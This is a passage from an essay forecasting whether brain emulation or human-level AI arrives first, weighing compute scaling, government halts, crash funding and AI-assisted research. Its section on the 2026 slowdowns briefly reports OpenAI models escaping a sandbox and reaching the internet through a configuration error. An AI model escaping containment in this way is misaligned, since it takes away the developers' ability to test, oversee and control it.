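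Aschenbrenner thought that much of this gain came from changes developers can make only once. They can go from spending a million dollars on a model to building clusters of chips that cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion, but after that their spending can't grow much faster than the economy. They can redesign chips specifically for AI, but only until the chips are fully specialised. Algorithms would keep improving, though more slowly once most of the talented people were already working on them. He was unsure how many tenfold increases human-level AI needs, but these limits made him much surer about when most of the increases would come. Human-level AI would arrive soon if this decade's scale-up is enough, but could otherwise take a very long time.

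Koene thinks that if the largest affordable clusters aren't enough for human-level AI, further scaling would probably cost more than hiring human researchers. Progress would then depend on new ideas, which might have to come from the brain. People will know within a few years whether scaling was enough, so he thinks anyone who wants to hedge should start on emulation now. He prefers emulation to neuroscience in general partly because the brain combines several algorithms, and researchers who study one region at a time can miss how those algorithms work together. He also wants models built from detailed scans of a particular brain, so that researchers could follow a single thought from beginning to end and check each step.

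The cost comparison is weak because a company pays to train a model once and can then run many copies. If a trillion-dollar cluster produced AI that did the work of ten million professionals earning $100,000 each, that work would be worth a trillion dollars a year, as much as the cluster cost. Scaling is more likely to stop because nobody can raise the money than because the result wouldn't be worth the cost.

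Koene hopes that emulation research will supply insights for AI. If it did, developers would probably use them to build human-level AI before anyone finished an emulation. Emulation would therefore come first only if machine learning stalled and brain research failed to restart it.

Even in Aschenbrenner's slow period, better chips would give developers two to three more tenfold increases over 20 years at the pace of Moore's law. If human-level AI needs somewhere between zero and ten more increases after this decade, with every number equally likely, chips alone would have a 20–30% chance of being enough within those 20 years. If better algorithms contributed as much again, the chance would be 40–60%. The range of ten is arbitrary, but the calculation shows that a stall of this kind would make the race fairly even rather than make emulation the clear favorite.

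Slower progress in chips would also make emulations more expensive to run. An emulation that would cost $40,000 an hour today would still cost $40–400 an hour if computing became 100 to 1,000 times cheaper. A laboratory could afford that for research, so expensive computing might delay the use of emulations more than their invention. The measurements that would reveal a long stall don't show one yet.

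### If governments halt AI

An international halt could delay AI even if machine learning still worked. Suppose that the halt has the same chance of collapsing every year, h. The probability that it lasts at least T years is then

P = e^(−hT)

| Yearly chance of collapse (h) | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 37 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 37% | 16% |
| 10% | 90% | 14% | 2% |
| 20% | 82% | 2% | under 0.1% |

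A halt to machine learning development that began today would need to last about 20 years for emulation to come first on Schons's schedule. It would have an even chance of lasting that long if its chance of ending in any given year (h) were about 3.5%.

The chance of collapse might fall as governments built agencies to enforce the rules and companies got used to them, but cheaper computing would raise it. If computing costs fell tenfold every five years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $100,000 after 20 years, and inspectors would have to watch thousands of organisations instead of a handful. Governments could also restrict chips, but that would make emulations harder to run.

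A halt to AI development could be much shorter if it began after AI could do most of the research for an emulation. By one estimate, the remaining laboratory work would take a year or more. With h at 20%, a halt has an 82% chance of lasting at least one year and a 55% chance of lasting at least three. But AI able to do nearly all of that research would be close to human level, and might already have reached it, in which case emulation would have come second. Governments would have to recognise when AI could do enough of the research but was still below human level, and stop development in that narrow gap.

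They would also be asking companies and rival countries to stop when the next step was most valuable and easiest to take. If that temptation raised h to 100%, the halt would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. The emulation project could weaken the halt further, because a learning rule copied from the brain might let somebody train powerful AI with far fewer chips, and inspectors who relied on counting chips could miss the training.

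### The slowdowns of 2026

AI companies slowed down in 2026, but only for weeks at a time. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed-off test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get onto the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

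Anthropic has announced the longest delay so far. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, it will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later models. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with security by January (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

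Amodei wants the law to slow every frontier company. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

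If human-level AI is five to ten generations of models away, a 90-day wait for each generation would delay it by between 15 months and two and a half years. An extra year or two could be very useful to people working on safety, but it is only 5–10% of the time that emulation needs. Amodei also says that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first.

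On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, instead proposed limits on how far superintelligent AI can surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Limits set above human level would not delay human-level AI.

No government has yet imposed even the milder measures. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) name competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. The practical tools for a slowdown are also missing. In July,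 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

Opinion can change quickly, though. On 12 September the four largest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), and Axios reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models. A disaster much worse than this year's incidents could lead to laws requiring a slowdown or a halt.

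One of Amodei's principles could also produce a long halt without anyone agreeing to one in advance. Under it, regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, so AI progress would stall if safety research did. Emulation would benefit most from a rule like this, because it would stop more capable AI while still allowing existing AI to be used for neuroscience. But for emulation to come first this way, safety research would have to fall short for about two decades, and governments would have to enforce the rule throughout.

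### If somebody pays for a crash programme

If researchers could finish an emulation sooner, a shorter delay in AI would be enough for emulation to come first. Schons roughly estimates that a first map of a human brain would cost $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage. The four largest technology companies could pay for it with about seven weeks of this year's capital spending, or with 1.4% of their capital spending each year for ten years at this year's level.

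More money would help most with work that teams can do in parallel. By one rough estimate, technicians would cut a human brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. To finish in a year, they would have to process about 3,300 blocks a day, and at an hour and a half of handling per block, that would take around a thousand people. The project would also need thousands of fast microscopes, and manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year. A determined government could probably provide both the staff and the microscopes.

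Other parts of the work would take a long time on any budget:

- Researchers have to wait for neurons in a dish to mature, and anyone who wants to know how a synapse changes over a month has to wait a month.
- Each stage, from a small brain to a mouse to a person, has to wait for the one before to show what to measure.
- New staff learn much of the laboratory work by doing it. Schons says that some of this knowledge takes years or decades to build up.
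- Even at five times human speed, checking that an emulation learns normally over a year would take at least ten weeks, and every failed check would mean correcting the model and starting again.

Discoveries could also add steps. Schons gives the example of researchers finding that they need to label hundreds of kinds of molecules to model a neuron accurately, after planning for only a few.

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a small brain could take as little as three years, and a complete map of a mouse brain about five. If the stages ran one after another and the human stage also took five years, a crash programme might take 13 years and finish around 2040. This schedule is very optimistic because it leaves almost no time for failures and assumes that researchers find a way around the need to record deep inside a living mammal's brain. In Sandberg's model, only 2.4% of the futures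 that produced an emulation did so before 2040.

A median forecast of 2040 for emulation would change the odds considerably. If the spreads are the same as before and the two technologies are not linked, emulation would have about a one-in-four chance of arriving before AI expected in 2032, and about a two-in-three chance of arriving before AI expected in 2050. But a crash programme in brain science would link them, because AI developers could use its early results.

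It is also hard to see who would start a crash programme for emulation. A government that expected human-level AI by 2032 would expect emulation to come too late, and one that expected it in 2050 would feel little urgency. The best time for a crash programme would be during a halt in AI development, when governments wanted the benefits of human-level intelligence but didn't trust AI. The halt would give the programme more time, and the programme would reduce how long the halt had to last. With h at 10%, cutting the wait for emulation from 20 years to 13 would raise the chance that the halt lasts long enough from 14% to 27%.

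### If brain data outruns understanding

Eth's hope for emulation depends on nanoscale probes, a technology he wanted researchers to develop but that nobody has built. These sensors would be small enough to sit among the parts of living neurons and numerous enough to follow whole circuits. Each would measure its surroundings, including the chemistry that electrodes don't detect.

He thought emulation was unlikely without them because wiring maps miss so much of the brain's processing, including the computing neurons do in their branches and the electric fields through which neurons influence one another. He also doubted Sandberg and Bostrom's plan to combine scans of dead tissue with experiments on neurons in dishes, because cells can behave very differently outside a living brain.

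Eth expected probes to help emulation more than brain-inspired AI, which needs less detailed data about the brain. Researchers could collect enough data to copy a brain before they understood it well enough to build AI from its principles.

Eth accepted that probes would also speed up brain-inspired AI relative to machine learning, but he thought this mattered less because the two brain-based technologies would probably arrive close together, with machine learning well before or after both. Suppose machine learning is due to reach human level in 2035, brain-inspired AI in 2045 and emulation in 2047. If probes brought emulation forward by six years and brain-inspired AI by three, emulation would arrive in 2041, a year before brain-inspired AI but still six years after machine learning. Eth's main aim was to keep brain-inspired AI, which he considered the most dangerous kind, from coming first,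 and his argument supports that aim better than it supports the claim that emulation will arrive before machine learning.

Recording a whole brain's activity would produce a manageable amount of data. Schons calculates that reading every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion readings a second. At one byte each, an hour of recording would take up 62 petabytes, far less than the images for a wiring map. The hard part would be putting billions of sensors into a living brain without harming it and getting their signals out.

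Researchers might get the same advantage without probes if they learned to predict neurons' behaviour from dead tissue, and the success of Shiu's fly model is somewhat encouraging.

But the lead over understanding would have to last until the emulation was finished. The last steps need data on how synapses change with learning, which is also the data AI developers would most want. They could train networks on it directly, without understanding it. Eth's argument therefore depends both on the brain being poorly understood and on brain data being of little use to AI until nearly all of it has been collected.

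### If AI short of human level does the work

AI might become very good at emulation research while remaining poor at other jobs. It already traces neurons, and it could soon design experiments, run laboratory robots and fit models to recordings. People could then use it to finish an emulation while it still lacked, for instance, the judgement to run a company.

Such an AI would probably be at least as good at improving AI. AI research happens mostly on computers, and its results can often be scored clearly. In October, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed better quantum circuits by proposing a design, getting feedback from an automated evaluator and trying again, with no human input between rounds (Business Standard). Much of machine learning research can work this way, unlike experiments on living neurons.

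A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of ten and leaves the rest alone, the time needed falls from T to

T × (1 − p + p/10)

Suppose that without this help emulation would take 22 years and human-level AI 23, to match the dates of 2048 and 2050. If AI can speed up half of the emulation work, an emulation would arrive in about 2039. The date for human-level AI depends on how much of AI research it can speed up:

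| Share of AI research that AI speeds up | Years until human-level AI | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 2045 |
| 50% | 13 | 2039 |
| 80% | 6 | 2033 |

Emulation comes first only if AI helps emulation research more than it helps AI research. That could happen if AI developers were short of computing power or electricity, since more ideas would be of little use if developers couldn't test them. It could also happen if the law kept AI from working on its successors but let it work on brains, as a much stricter version of Amodei's waiting period might.

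Otherwise the scenario needs a strange kind of AI, one that could work out how the brain learns but couldn't use that knowledge to improve itself. METR found that AI accounted for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, at least on measurable work, which suggests that AI research is among the first kinds of science that AI speeds up.

### If the definition is looser

Emulation could come first under a looser definition. Fudan University's model could already qualify if only the number of neurons counted. Even the minimum conditions that Zanichelli and colleagues set don't require a model to learn. Schons is stricter and thinks a viable emulation must also include changes in wiring due to activity, certain cells other than neurons, and chemical systems such as hormones.

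A generic emulation, which would combine data from many people, would also be easier to build than a copy of one person. But adults store what they know in the particular connections of their brains. An average of many people's wiring probably wouldn't contain anybody's knowledge of English or accounting, so a generic emulation might have to learn such things from scratch. If it ran at five times human speed, it would go through 18 years of growing up in about three and a half years. It could become a human-level mind this way only if its builders knew the rules by which a young brain changes.

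An emulation that couldn't learn would probably arrive years before one that could. It would lose track of what it was doing after a few minutes, so it couldn't do a day's work. It would still be a great scientific achievement, and some people would claim that emulation had beaten AI.
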